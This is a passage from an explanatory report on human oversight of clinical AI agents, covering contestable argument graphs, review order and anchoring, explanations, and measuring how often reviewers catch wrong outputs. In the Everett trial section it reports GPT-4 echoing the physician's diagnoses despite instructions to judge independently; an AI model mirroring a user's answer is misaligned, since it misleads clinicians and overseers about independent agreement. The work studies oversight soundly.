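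Adding an argument is often safer than changing a score. Suppose the laboratory finds that the woman's blood sample came from another patient, and someone adds this as an attack on the kidney argument, with a strength of 0.9. The kidney argument falls from 0.9 to 0.09, and dabigatran rises to about 0.86. That is higher than the original 0.7 because the clinician had overwritten the earlier doubt about her age, so the new attack weakened that doubt along with the blood test. If the clinician had entered the blood test as a separate attacker, the doubt about her age would have remained and dabigatran would have ended at 0.67.

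### What an edit can and cannot do

Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument in favour of a recommendation never lowers the recommendation's final strength, and raising the score of an argument against it never raises that strength. The same holds when arguments are added. An argument that attacks an argument against the recommendation counts as being in favour of it.

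The proof allows for edits that have no effect. If one supporting argument already has a strength of 1, the combined support S is also 1, and adding more supporters doesn't change the result. A more serious problem is that such a supporter limits how far attacking arguments can lower the result. With a neutral base score of 0.5 and a supporter at 1, the final strength is 1 − 0.5A, where A is the combined strength of the attackers, so even the most serious contraindication cannot bring it below 0.5. If kidney failure should always rule out a drug, the hospital therefore needs a fixed rule outside the graph.

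An edit can also be too small to change the recommendation. If the clinician had raised the kidney argument only to 0.7, dabigatran would have ended at 0.55 and the recommendation would have stayed the same. The proof concerns only the direction of the change, so an edit based on a misread blood test has the same effect as a correct one.

Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, work backwards from the result a user wants. They give each link between arguments a weight, which expresses how relevant one argument is to another, and calculate how strongly the result depends on each weight. Their algorithm, which they tested on synthetic graphs, then adjusts the weights step by step until the recommendation reaches the chosen strength. On a ward, calculating how strongly the result depends on each weight would be useful because it could show the pharmacist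 which link to check. Adjusting the weights to produce a chosen answer is harder to justify in medicine, where recommendations are supposed to follow from the evidence.

### Forerunners, and what the graph costs in accuracy

*ArgMed-Agents* (2024) applied the idea to clinical reasoning. Its language-model agents argue according to a template for clinical discussion, and the system represents the conflicts between their arguments as a graph. A solver then selects a coherent set of arguments to support the decision. The paper reports that this method was more accurate on complex clinical problems than other ways of prompting a model.

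Freedman and colleagues tested their argumentative language models on general claims and on 500 medical claims adapted from licensing exam questions. For each claim, the model wrote and scored one argument for it and one against. In a deeper version, it did the same for each of those arguments. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged 85% of the medical claims correctly. With the smaller graph, it judged 83% correctly when the claim's base score was the model's own confidence in it, but only 74% when the base score was a neutral 0.5. This trade-off is awkward because the neutral score, though less accurate, makes the verdict depend entirely on arguments that people can inspect and edit.

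The same problem appeared with a newer model than GPT-4o. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compared methods on six sets of debates and discussions, including Supreme Court cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash predicted 74.4% of outcomes correctly when asked directly and about 65% with Freedman and colleagues' method. Han and colleagues' own method, which builds arguments from the speakers' positions, reached 78.4%, but it took its starting score from a second model that was right 77.0% of the time without any graph. None of these data were medical, but they suggest that a hospital should compare a graph with the plain model on its own task before accepting that the graph does not reduce accuracy.

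### How ArgEval builds a graph for every patient

The systems above build a new graph for each question. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) instead build general graphs in advance and adapt them to each patient. They tested their system, ArgEval, on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

The researchers split four clinical guidelines into 67 passages, and a language model listed all 179 treatments the passages mentioned. They kept nine single treatments that each appeared in at least three of the guidelines. An oncologist confirmed that the nine covered the most common options.

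For each treatment, a language model then wrote arguments for and against it, and gave each argument a score and a condition for when it applies. For example, one argument against a treatment applies only if the tumour involves an "eloquent" area of the brain (one needed for functions such as speech or movement) or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well someone manages daily life. In some versions, the model also followed a short list of questions, developed with an expert, about contraindications, evidence of benefit and better alternatives.

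When a case arrives, a language model reads the description and fills in facts such as age, Karnofsky score and whether an eloquent area is involved. The software deletes every argument whose condition is not met, together with any arguments attached to it, and applies DF-QuAD to the rest. It does this for all nine treatments and ranks them by final strength. Because the arguments already exist, the language model generates little text for each patient. Every version of ArgEval generated less than half as much text as the plain models did.

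Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on 360 invented patients, covering every combination of four ages, three results of a tumour marker, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. An algorithm based on an oncologist's advice labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, giving 3,240 labels. ArgEval's 16 versions matched between 44% and 88% of the labels, while the two plain language models matched 88% and 86%.

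### Two corrections from one patient

The researchers then chose a version of ArgEval with middling results and contested its output for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval had correctly recommended the lower of two radiotherapy doses, but it ranked the higher dose and surgery, both unsuitable, above a chemotherapy drug that was a reasonable option.

The graph for the higher dose contained two arguments against it, both based on the correct point that elderly patients usually do better on the lower dose. Four arguments for the higher dose, based on the claim that it suits patients in good general condition, outweighed them. The researchers raised the scores of the arguments against it slightly and lowered the scores of the arguments for it until the treatment's final score was just below 0.5.

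Surgery's score was wrong for a different reason. The graph already contained the right contraindications, but the language model had failed to recognise that they apply to a tumour in the thalamus. Changing the scores would not have corrected that failure, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions of two facts that the model had to extract from each case. Surgery's score then fell sharply.

They reran all 360 patient cases with both corrections. About 250 more labels matched, which raised the share of matching labels from 80.1% to 87.8%. A measure of how well the treatments were ranked, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.965 to 0.978.

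This is a good demonstration that one contest can improve other cases, but the size of the gain is probably a poor guide to what would happen in real clinics. A third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, which is much rarer in practice, so a correction about that location applied to 120 of them. The researchers measured the improvement on the same patients that included the contested case, and had no separate set to check it. The scoring was also lenient near the threshold, since a final strength of 0.49 counted as a match for "not recommended".

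The corrected version matched only about three more of the 3,240 labels than the language model alone, but it ranked the treatments better (0.978 against 0.958). Its other advantage is that people can see and change the reasons behind its rankings. A hospital could instead add a sentence about thalamic tumours to the language model's instructions, but the experiment did not test whether that would work as well.

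### Correcting a case or correcting the rule

Raising the kidney argument for one woman is a local correction because it changes her result but not the next patient's graph. Both ArgEval corrections were global because they changed material that the system reuses for everyone. Leofante and colleagues draw a similar distinction between challenging one output and challenging the whole model, but in a general graph the two can differ by a single keystroke.

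The ward needs both local and global corrections. The woman's blood test is a fact about her, so it belongs in her graph. But if the agent gives the kidney argument a score of only 0.4 for every patient with documented kidney failure, a global correction fixes the score for all of them. With local corrections alone, staff would have to correct each patient's graph separately, and somebody on a busy shift will eventually forget.

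A mistaken global correction spreads as easily as a correct one. Suppose the agent proposes stopping a beta-blocker for 200 patients a year, 20 of whom take it for a rhythm disorder. After the dispute over the cardiologist's letter, someone adds "stopping this drug can make the heart race" to the general graph with a score of 0.9, but forgets to limit it to patients with a rhythm disorder. If the supporting arguments again score 0.8, all 200 proposals now end at 0.45, and the 180 patients without a rhythm disorder stay on a drug that may be causing their falls. Staff may not notice the mistake, because the agent no longer makes these proposals and they have nothing to contest.

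ArgEval's uneven results suggest the same risk. Dejl and colleagues think the results varied so much between versions because any flaw in a general graph affects every case that uses it.

A sensible rule is to let local corrections take effect at once, subject to the ward's rules on who may edit, and to test global ones first. To test a global correction, the ward can rerun the edited graph on stored cases from the silent trial and list every recommendation that changes. If the ward reuses the facts already extracted from those cases, every change must come from the edit, because the formula is deterministic. A second person then reviews the list and, in the example above, would see 200 withdrawn proposals where the editor had expected 20.

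### Holding every decision until review ends

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* also uses an argument graph. In its workflow, which comes from outside medicine, no decision takes effect until a human steward finishes reviewing it. In one invented example, the agents have to decide whether an air-conditioning unit is faulty because of a drifting temperature sensor or a loose linkage on a damper, the flap that controls airflow.

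One argument that the sensor caused the fault cites a service bulletin whose title mentions sensor drift. A counterargument is that the bulletin covers serial numbers ending in 1000 to 1999, while this unit's ends in 2407. Before review, the sensor scores 0.907 and the linkage 0.839. (Unlike DF-QuAD, this formula subtracts total opposition from total support, so scores can be negative.) The steward rejects the bulletin argument and adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor did not clear the fault. The sensor's score drops to −1.016, which puts the linkage first, and the steward authorises the result. A clinical agent could make the same mistake by citing, for a patient over 80, a guideline that excludes that age group.

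An auditor can recompute the decision from the stored arguments without running a language model again, which would help a hospital investigate an injury months after the vendor has replaced the model.

The workflow would shorten review without removing it. At an example site with 247 data points to classify, the 229 clear ones would get a brief check and the 18 ambiguous ones would get a full debate between agents. Only verified decisions may serve as precedents, and if a reviewer later withdraws a precedent, the software flags every decision that relied on it. This would be a useful safeguard for global corrections on a ward.

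Most of this workflow is still a design. The available software runs the full process on one invented data point, and the brief checks and the gate for precedents are proposals. Nobody has measured how the workflow affects review time or decision quality.

### Where the scores come from

A critic could fairly question the kidney argument's score of 0.4, because a language model usually picks the scores in these systems. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* acknowledges that such scores are uncalibrated and can vary between runs.

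Freedman and colleagues reply that people would disagree about the strength of an argument too, so it makes more sense to judge the scores by whether they lead to correct verdicts. Dejl and colleagues add that asking a model directly for a score has worked better in earlier tests than more complicated methods. These replies support using the scores in a tested system, but a clinician contests one recommendation at a time, and the replies don't show that any single score is reliable.

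The choice of formula can also change the recommendation. Suppose three supporters score 0.4 each and one attacker scores 0.9. DF-QuAD gives the recommendation 0.44, so the software withdraws it. Quadratic energy, another standard formula, adds up the scores on each side instead of multiplying and gives 0.54, so the patient gets the drug. Repetition also gives a doubt too much weight. If a language model states the same doubt twice in different words, with a score of 0.4 each time, DF-QuAD treats the two as a single attacker of 0.64.

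The data-governance paper proposes using a written scoring guide and independent assessors to test whether people agree on the scores. A hospital could also raise and lower each score by 0.15 and send the case to a person if the recommendation changes. The corrected recommendation against dabigatran would fail that check, because lowering the kidney argument's score from 0.9 to 0.75 causes the drug to be recommended again. When such a small change reverses the result, that is a good reason to reassess the patient and to use a fixed rule for kidney failure.

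### Whether the arguments are the model's real reasons

A language model can write a plausible argument that had no influence on what the model itself would have recommended. Freedman and colleagues answer that this doesn't matter for the verdict, because the formula computes it only from the written arguments. The graph therefore accurately shows how the system reached its result, even if it reveals little about the language model.

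This reply is convincing about the calculation but less so about its inputs. The graph does not show why the model left out an argument or misread a scan report. ArgEval's error about surgery began when the model extracted facts from the case, before the formula was applied. And when the root's base score is the model's own confidence, part of the verdict comes from a number that no argument explains. Vasileiou and colleagues want every argument to link to the passage it came from. That would help the pharmacist check the arguments in the graph, but she would still have to notice the missing letter herself.

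### Time, and tests with clinicians

Reading a graph takes time. The one for the higher radiotherapy dose had six arguments, so if all nine treatments had as many, a clinician would have 54 to read for one patient. Dejl and colleagues limited their graphs to two levels partly to spare users this effort, and Freedman and colleagues suggest showing only the arguments that affect the result most. Global corrections also reduce the effort, since one careful edit may save many later ones. But Vasileiou and colleagues list as an open question whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than deciding without the system.

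Only tests with clinicians can settle that question, and such testing has hardly begun. In the ArgEval study, the researchers made the corrections themselves, knowing the right answers, and left user studies to future work. Freedman and colleagues also planned human evaluations but had not carried them out. *ArgMed-Agents* reports that its explanations increased users' confidence, but confidence can rise even when the recommendation is wrong.

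The application closest to the ward's medication agent is still a plan. *Application of Artificial Intelligence for the Retrieval, Processing and Generation of Knowledge* (Villarroya-Martínez, 2026) proposes a doctoral project on agents that would retrieve clinical evidence, build argument graphs and evaluate them for tasks including medication reconciliation, which means checking a patient's drug lists against one another. Villarroya-Martínez describes the planned contribution as mainly theoretical and notes that no existing system connects all these steps.

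## Choosing what the reviewer sees first

The ward's pharmacist can read the medication agent's proposal before she opens the patient's record, or review his drugs herself first. If she starts from "stop the beta-blocker", she may look only for evidence about falls and blood pressure. Starting from the record makes her more likely to find the cardiologist's letter, but she then has to do a full medication review for every patient, which is the work the hospital bought the agent to reduce.

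Anchoring is the psychological term for the influence of early information on later judgements. A hospital can try to control it by choosing the order in which a reviewer sees information.

| Order | What it should prevent | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's output first | Overlooking something the agent noticed | Lowest, because the reviewer starts from a finished proposal |
| Reviewer's judgement first | Anchoring on a wrong output | A full review of each case, then the output |
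| Both independently, then a comparison | Reviewer and agent influencing each other | A full review, plus time to settle differences |
| Evidence for and against, with no recommendation | Accepting an answer without weighing it | Reading both sides and deciding alone |

Making reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the output is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people so that they think a problem through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" in medicine and aviation. It adds that users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

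Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice had encouraging early results among non-clinicians. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants who answered first relied less on wrong AI advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a similar benefit among trainee teachers, but also describes the risk that people who have written down an answer will defend it even when the advice that contradicts it is correct. Experiments with clinicians have provided much less support for judging first.

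### Two orders with an accurate AI

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested two of these orders with 70 US physicians. Nearly all worked in internal medicine, and 39 were residents, who are still in specialist training. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Two other physicians scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each answer came from.

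The AI was GPT-4 with a long set of custom instructions. In the AI-first workflow, 27 physicians pasted in the case and read the system's diagnoses and next steps before answering. In the AI-second workflow, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the system's response, and either kept or revised their answers. In both workflows, the system could also produce a table that compared the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticised each one, and physicians could ask it further questions.

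| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

The 3-point difference between the two workflows was not statistically significant (95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval from 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient.

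The 75% is the score of the AI-second group's own first answers, not of a separate group, so the rise from 75% to 82% includes any gain from simply looking at the case again. A second look can't explain the AI-first group's lead over 75%, because those physicians answered only once and sessions were randomly assigned to a workflow.

A second opinion from the AI sometimes made answers worse. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

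Judging first took longer, at 688 seconds per case against 631, but the difference was not significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. For a physician with forty proposals to review, an extra 57 to 92 seconds each would add between 38 minutes and about an hour. Medication proposals are simpler than these cases, so the added time may be shorter.

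### When the AI copies the clinician

The AI-second workflow was supposed to give two independent opinions. The model received the case and the physician's answers in the same message, but was instructed to analyse the case by itself before considering the answers.

The model did not reliably do this. Everett and colleagues took the first answers of 29 physicians in the AI-second group, which the AI had seen, and checked whether the AI's list of five diagnoses contained all three of the physician's. It did in 14 of the 29 cases (48%). When they compared the same answers with lists the AI had written for the same cases in the AI-first group, without seeing a physician's answer, one of 29 lists (3%) contained all three. For the recommended next steps, complete overlap was 52% when the AI had seen the physician's answer and 24% when it had not.

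This analysis was planned after the trial and covered only two of the six cases, and another language model judged whether two diagnoses matched. A list of five also has room for the physician's three ideas without losing the model's best one. But the difference is large, and it means the AI's agreement may only reflect what the physician typed in.

The trial therefore tested a physician who judged first and an AI that had read her judgement, rather than independent review followed by comparison. Keeping the two judgements separate is technically simple. The agent can run on the record before the reviewer starts, and the software can store its output where neither the agent nor the reviewer can change it, as in a silent trial. The radiologists in the German breast-screening study worked in a similar way. It is better to leave the reviewer's answer out of the agent's prompt than to include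 it and tell the agent to ignore it.

### What judging first changes

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer makes people less inclined to accept the AI's correct answers, so an average score can't show whether judging first protects them from its mistakes. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) measured both effects by asking 19 veterinary radiologists to mark which of 33 findings were present in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results along with the image, and eight had to record their own answers first.

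Those who judged first agreed with the AI slightly less often, on 89% of findings compared with 91%. After seeing the AI's results, they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step did not measurably slow the radiologists down, but the groups were small and radiologists vary a lot in speed.

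The next table covers the findings on which radiologists tend to agree, where the reference diagnosis is most reliable.

| | AI first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Radiologist's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first gained 4 points when the AI was wrong and lost 2 when it was right. If q is the share of the AI's outputs that are correct, judging first raises overall accuracy when

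4(1 − q) > 2q,

which means when q is below two-thirds. On these figures the AI would have to be wrong more than a third of the time before judging first improved accuracy. This AI was right about 94% of the time across all findings.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but on a ward some errors do more harm than others. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, judging first becomes worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does about eight times as much harm as rejecting a correct one (2 × 0.94 divided by 4 × 0.06). That could be true of a proposal to stop a beta-blocker, but it is unlikely for a suggestion to move a vitamin tablet to the morning. Each figure in the table is uncertain by 1 to 4 points, so a hospital can reuse the method but should not rely on the ratio of eight.

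Radiologists who judged first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. On a ward where disagreements should reach the pharmacist or the adjudicator, reviewers who judge first may therefore raise fewer of them.

### When the AI starts to fail

The strongest reason to judge first is that the agent may become unreliable without anyone noticing. An experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this. The figures below come from a short commentary on the experiment, *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), so readers should check them against the paper before relying on them.

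According to Neely, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Six physicians (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

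One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve performance. In the last block, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

This result is surprising because an AI that is always wrong should do the most harm to people who see its answer first. Physicians who judged first may sometimes have made the same mistake as the AI and then taken its answer as confirmation. The mismatched cues may also have led them to commit to a wrong answer early. Neely's account doesn't include data that would test either explanation.

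Chance could also explain much of the gap. If each group had 24 physicians and individual scores in the last block had a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for a 13-point difference would run from about −1 to 27 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it provides no evidence that judging first protects patients when an AI breaks down.

The AI was always wrong, yet physicians still classified 58% of cases correctly overall, so they rejected its advice in most cases. Neely gives no score for physicians working without AI, so some of the drop to 58% may reflect how hard it was to classify a sound that did not match the picture.

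### Why the two experiments differ

The two experiments' findings on review order are closer than they first seem, since neither found that judging before seeing the AI's output improved results. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial did well with the AI in either order, while those classifying heart sounds did badly in both orders once the AI failed.

The AI's accuracy probably explains most of this. Everett and colleagues' system scored at least as well as the physicians who used it, so relying on it usually helped. The heart-sound AI was about as reliable at first but gave no correct answers by the end, so physicians who had learned to rely on it were drawing on experience that no longer applied. Everett and colleagues don't report separate results for cases in which their AI was wrong, so their trial can't show which order is safer in those cases.

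The tasks also differed in how easily physicians could check the AI. In a written case, the evidence stays on the screen. One physician noticed that the system had described a patient as having a fever, looked back at the recorded temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and objected. The system then corrected itself. A physician classifying a heart sound has to compare the AI's answer with what they heard, and two physicians may hear the same sound differently.

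Seniority is a less likely explanation. About 38% of the heart-sound participants were still in training, compared with 56% in Everett and colleagues' trial. Preparation may have mattered more. The physicians in that trial watched a live demonstration, had a facilitator available throughout, and were reminded that the system could make mistakes.

Feedback might have helped the heart-sound group. If physicians learned the true diagnosis after each case, more of them would probably notice a system's accuracy falling from 90% to 50%. But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found none that gave users feedback on performance. On a ward, feedback would also arrive late. The pharmacist may not learn until a week later that stopping a drug was a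 mistake, or may never learn it if the patient has gone home.

Other evidence supports the findings of these two experiments. The only study of order in Jackson and colleagues' review found that clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, especially among participants who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably the people forcing is supposed to help.

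### Whether explanations help

Most systems show an explanation with the output, so a reviewer who sees the output first usually sees the explanation first too. Designers hoped the explanation would help clinicians notice a bad recommendation. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised survey, published in *JAMA* in 2023, of clinicians diagnosing hospitalised patients from written cases. The clinicians struggled to recognise biased models even with image-based explanations. Jackson and colleagues list the survey among the studies in which wrong advice lowered performance, and among those in which explanations had no effect on performance.

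Later trials have had mixed results. Thirteen of the studies in the review tested whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. In studies published in 2024, explanations improved accuracy in remote screening for strep throat, had no effect when clinicians graded brain tumours, and worsened the decisions of specialist optometrists who were shown ambiguous AI outputs.

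An overall improvement can also hide harm. In three studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong, and two of those three were among the five with a positive result. If the AI is right often enough, more persuasive advice raises average performance even though it makes the AI's mistakes harder to reject. Language models may increase this risk because they write persuasively about almost anything. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which model-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors of some importance.

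Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how much work it takes to check. The physician who caught the false fever only had to find one number. *AI Watchdog* describes five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

This suggests that the medication agent should show specific findings that the pharmacist can check against the record. If it shows "Standing blood pressure 92/60 on Tuesday" with a link to the nurse's entry, she can confirm the reading in a few seconds and would notice if the entry belonged to another patient. A paragraph on how beta-blockers contribute to falls is harder to use. It is accurate in general, but she would have to do the whole review herself to find out whether it should decide this man's treatment. The agent also cannot link to a letter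 it never received. Listing the documents it could not read would help, although none of these trials tested such a list.

The reader's level of experience may also matter. In one study in the review, explanations helped experts when the AI was uncertain but did not help less experienced clinicians. Consultants and newly qualified physicians could reasonably be shown different screens, but one study is weak evidence for building two versions.

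### Leaving out the recommendation

Another approach is to withhold the AI's answer, so that the reviewer has nothing to accept. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of this idea with 228 US critical care physicians. Physicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, which raise blood pressure.

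Each physician chose treatments for four to six difficult cases. The AI looked for similar past patients and estimated the risk of death under each of 12 treatments. One group saw the single treatment with the lowest estimated risk, a second saw two or three low-risk options to consider, and a third saw one to three high-risk options to avoid. Everyone also decided one case without AI. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, without seeing the AI's output. The researchers counted a choice as optimal if it had the top rating.

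| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although the researchers had expected the less directive formats to protect physicians from poor advice. None of the three formats differed significantly from having no AI, so the trial does not show that any of them improves care.

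The physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than the AI, mainly by adjusting its advice. When the advice was poor, they often chose a plan one step away from it, such as one with the recommended amount of fluid but a different decision about vasopressors. These plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. Several physicians wrote that the AI had made them reconsider the case, and one said it felt as if "someone else was watching over me".

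Physicians also followed some advice too readily. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they had not seen the recommendation, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

The options also frustrated some physicians when opposing suggestions came with similar confidence, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather see what to do. A warning can mislead as much as a recommendation can. When the AI wrongly advised against a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose that treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

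Sivaraman and colleagues chose cases in which both physicians and the AI struggle, so their results may not apply to easier decisions. The judgements of five experts are also only a proxy for patient survival. Still, the results suggest that a screen with only "accept" and "reject" would lose some of the benefit, because the best answer was often a modified version of the advice.

None of these formats gave physicians arguments for and against a treatment. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, 2025) describes a study that comes closer, in which medical students and clinicians choose between two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification. In one version, a single system presents both diagnoses. In the other, two systems each defend one. Data collection was still under way when the paper was written, so it reports no measured effect. Every participant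 first completes five cases with an ordinary recommendation, so the effect of the new format will be hard to separate from the effect of practice.

One untested option for an argument graph is for the ward to show the pharmacist the arguments about dabigatran and hide the computed recommendation until she has decided. Jackson and colleagues mention a study in which people agreed with an AI less when given neutral information than when told what to do. Less agreement is useful when the AI is wrong but harmful when it is right, so the ward would need to see the results for both kinds of case.

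### Choosing an order for the ward

The trials support showing the reviewer an agent's proposal first, with a link to each fact it relies on, if the agent has done well in a silent trial and the reviewer can quickly check the proposal against the record. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians did at least as well when they saw the proposal first as when they judged the case first, and they took no longer. The reviewer should be able to change a proposal as easily as accept it.

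For decisions that are hard to reverse, the ward may still want two opinions. It should then store the agent's output before the reviewer begins, hide each answer from the other side until both are complete, and treat a disagreement as a contest. No trial described here shows that this produces better decisions, but it means that agreement between the two carries some information, which it does not if the agent has read the reviewer's answer. Because every decision needs a full review, a ward could probably do this only for a short list of drugs.

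The hospital should not rely on having reviewers judge a case before they see the agent's output as its safeguard against an agent that has started to fail. The heart-sound experiment gives no reason to expect this to work, and most of the physicians in it did not notice the failure. The sepsis results also do not justify replacing recommendations with lists of treatments to avoid.

A ward that is unsure which display order to use can compare them before the agent goes live. It can use stored cases from the silent trial, including some in which experts judged the agent's proposal to be wrong. It can randomly assign each pharmacist to one display order, give all of them the same mixture of right and wrong proposals, and record their decisions and the time they take. The ward should keep the results for right and wrong proposals separate, since a display order that helps with one kind may do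 harm with the other.

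## Measuring how often reviewers catch a wrong output

A reviewer improves an agent's outputs by putting wrong ones right and damages them by changing right ones. Which effect is larger depends partly on how often the agent is right to begin with. Let a be the share of its outputs that are right, c the catch rate and f the false override rate. (In the earlier formula for "Are you sure?", c stood for something else.) After review, the share of right outputs is

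a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c.

The first part counts the right outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones that she corrects.

Suppose the medication agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are right, and the pharmacist corrects 40 of the 100 wrong ones. If she also changes 2% of the right ones (18) to wrong ones, 922 proposals, or 92.2%, end up right. If she does this to 5% of them (45), 89.5% end up right, slightly fewer than the 90% without her review.

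Review raises accuracy as long as (1 − a)c is greater than af. The break-even point is therefore

f = c(1 − a)/a.

With a = 0.90 and c = 0.40, this is about 4.4%. If the agent is right 98% of the time, it drops to 0.8%. The pharmacist then catches eight of the 20 wrong proposals in 1,000, so her checks do more harm than good if she spoils more than eight of the 980 right ones. A pharmacist whose checks improved a less accurate agent's proposals may therefore make a more accurate agent's proposals worse, even if she works the same way as before.

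The formula assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that someone reviews all of them, and that c and f stay the same when the agent improves. The last assumption is doubtful, because reviewers have less reason to check a better agent's work closely. The formula also assumes that every error does equal harm. If accepting a wrong proposal does h times as much harm as spoiling a right one, the break-even point becomes hc(1 − a)/a. With h = 10 and an agent that is right 98% of the time, the pharmacist could spoil up to 8% of the right proposals and still prevent more harm than they cause.

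### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Hospitals can easily count overrides, but the count includes cases where the reviewer changed a right proposal to a wrong one, so a manager may mistake a high count for careful review. If two pharmacists each make 58 overrides, one might catch 40 wrong proposals and spoil 18 right ones, leaving the ward with 92.2% right proposals. The other might catch 13 and spoil 45, leaving it with 86.8%.

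Counting how often reviewers override an AI can be a misleading way to measure how often they catch its errors. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before seeing an AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, where 32% of their final diagnoses were correct. With that AI, a higher override rate would probably have meant more wrong diagnoses.

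### Planting known errors

In routine work, a wrong output that the reviewer accepts looks the same as a right one, so nobody can count the misses. A hospital can instead give reviewers outputs that experts have already judged. The stored cases from the silent trial are suitable, since they include the agent's own mistakes. The test has to run outside live care, on a copy of the record system or in a simulation, so that a missed error cannot reach a patient. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* used a physical simulation with 38 intensive care physicians, in sessions of about an hour.

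*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* offers a simple way to mix right and wrong outputs. Each participant read 24 chest X-rays with AI advice, which was right for 18 and wrong for six. The researchers made the wrong advice plausible enough to need checking. They put two cases with wrong advice in each block of eight, varied the order between participants, and told nobody how many errors to expect.

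Keeping the number secret matters because a warning changes how people behave. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. On the type of image where the AI's advice was misleading, the first-phase error rate was 13% among participants told that the AI was "20% wrong", 20% among those told the equivalent "80% correct", and 29% among those told nothing. Staff should know that their hospital runs such tests, but announcing that today's batch contains planted errors will probably make the measured catch rate higher than the ward's usual rate.

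The test should record whether the reviewer accepted the wrong output, corrected it, or replaced it with a different mistake. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) counted any answer that differed from the AI's as an override, including when a radiologist replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. That is a reasonable way to study reliance, but it would overstate the catch rate. A pharmacist who sees that the beta-blocker should continue but enters double the dose should not count as having caught the error.

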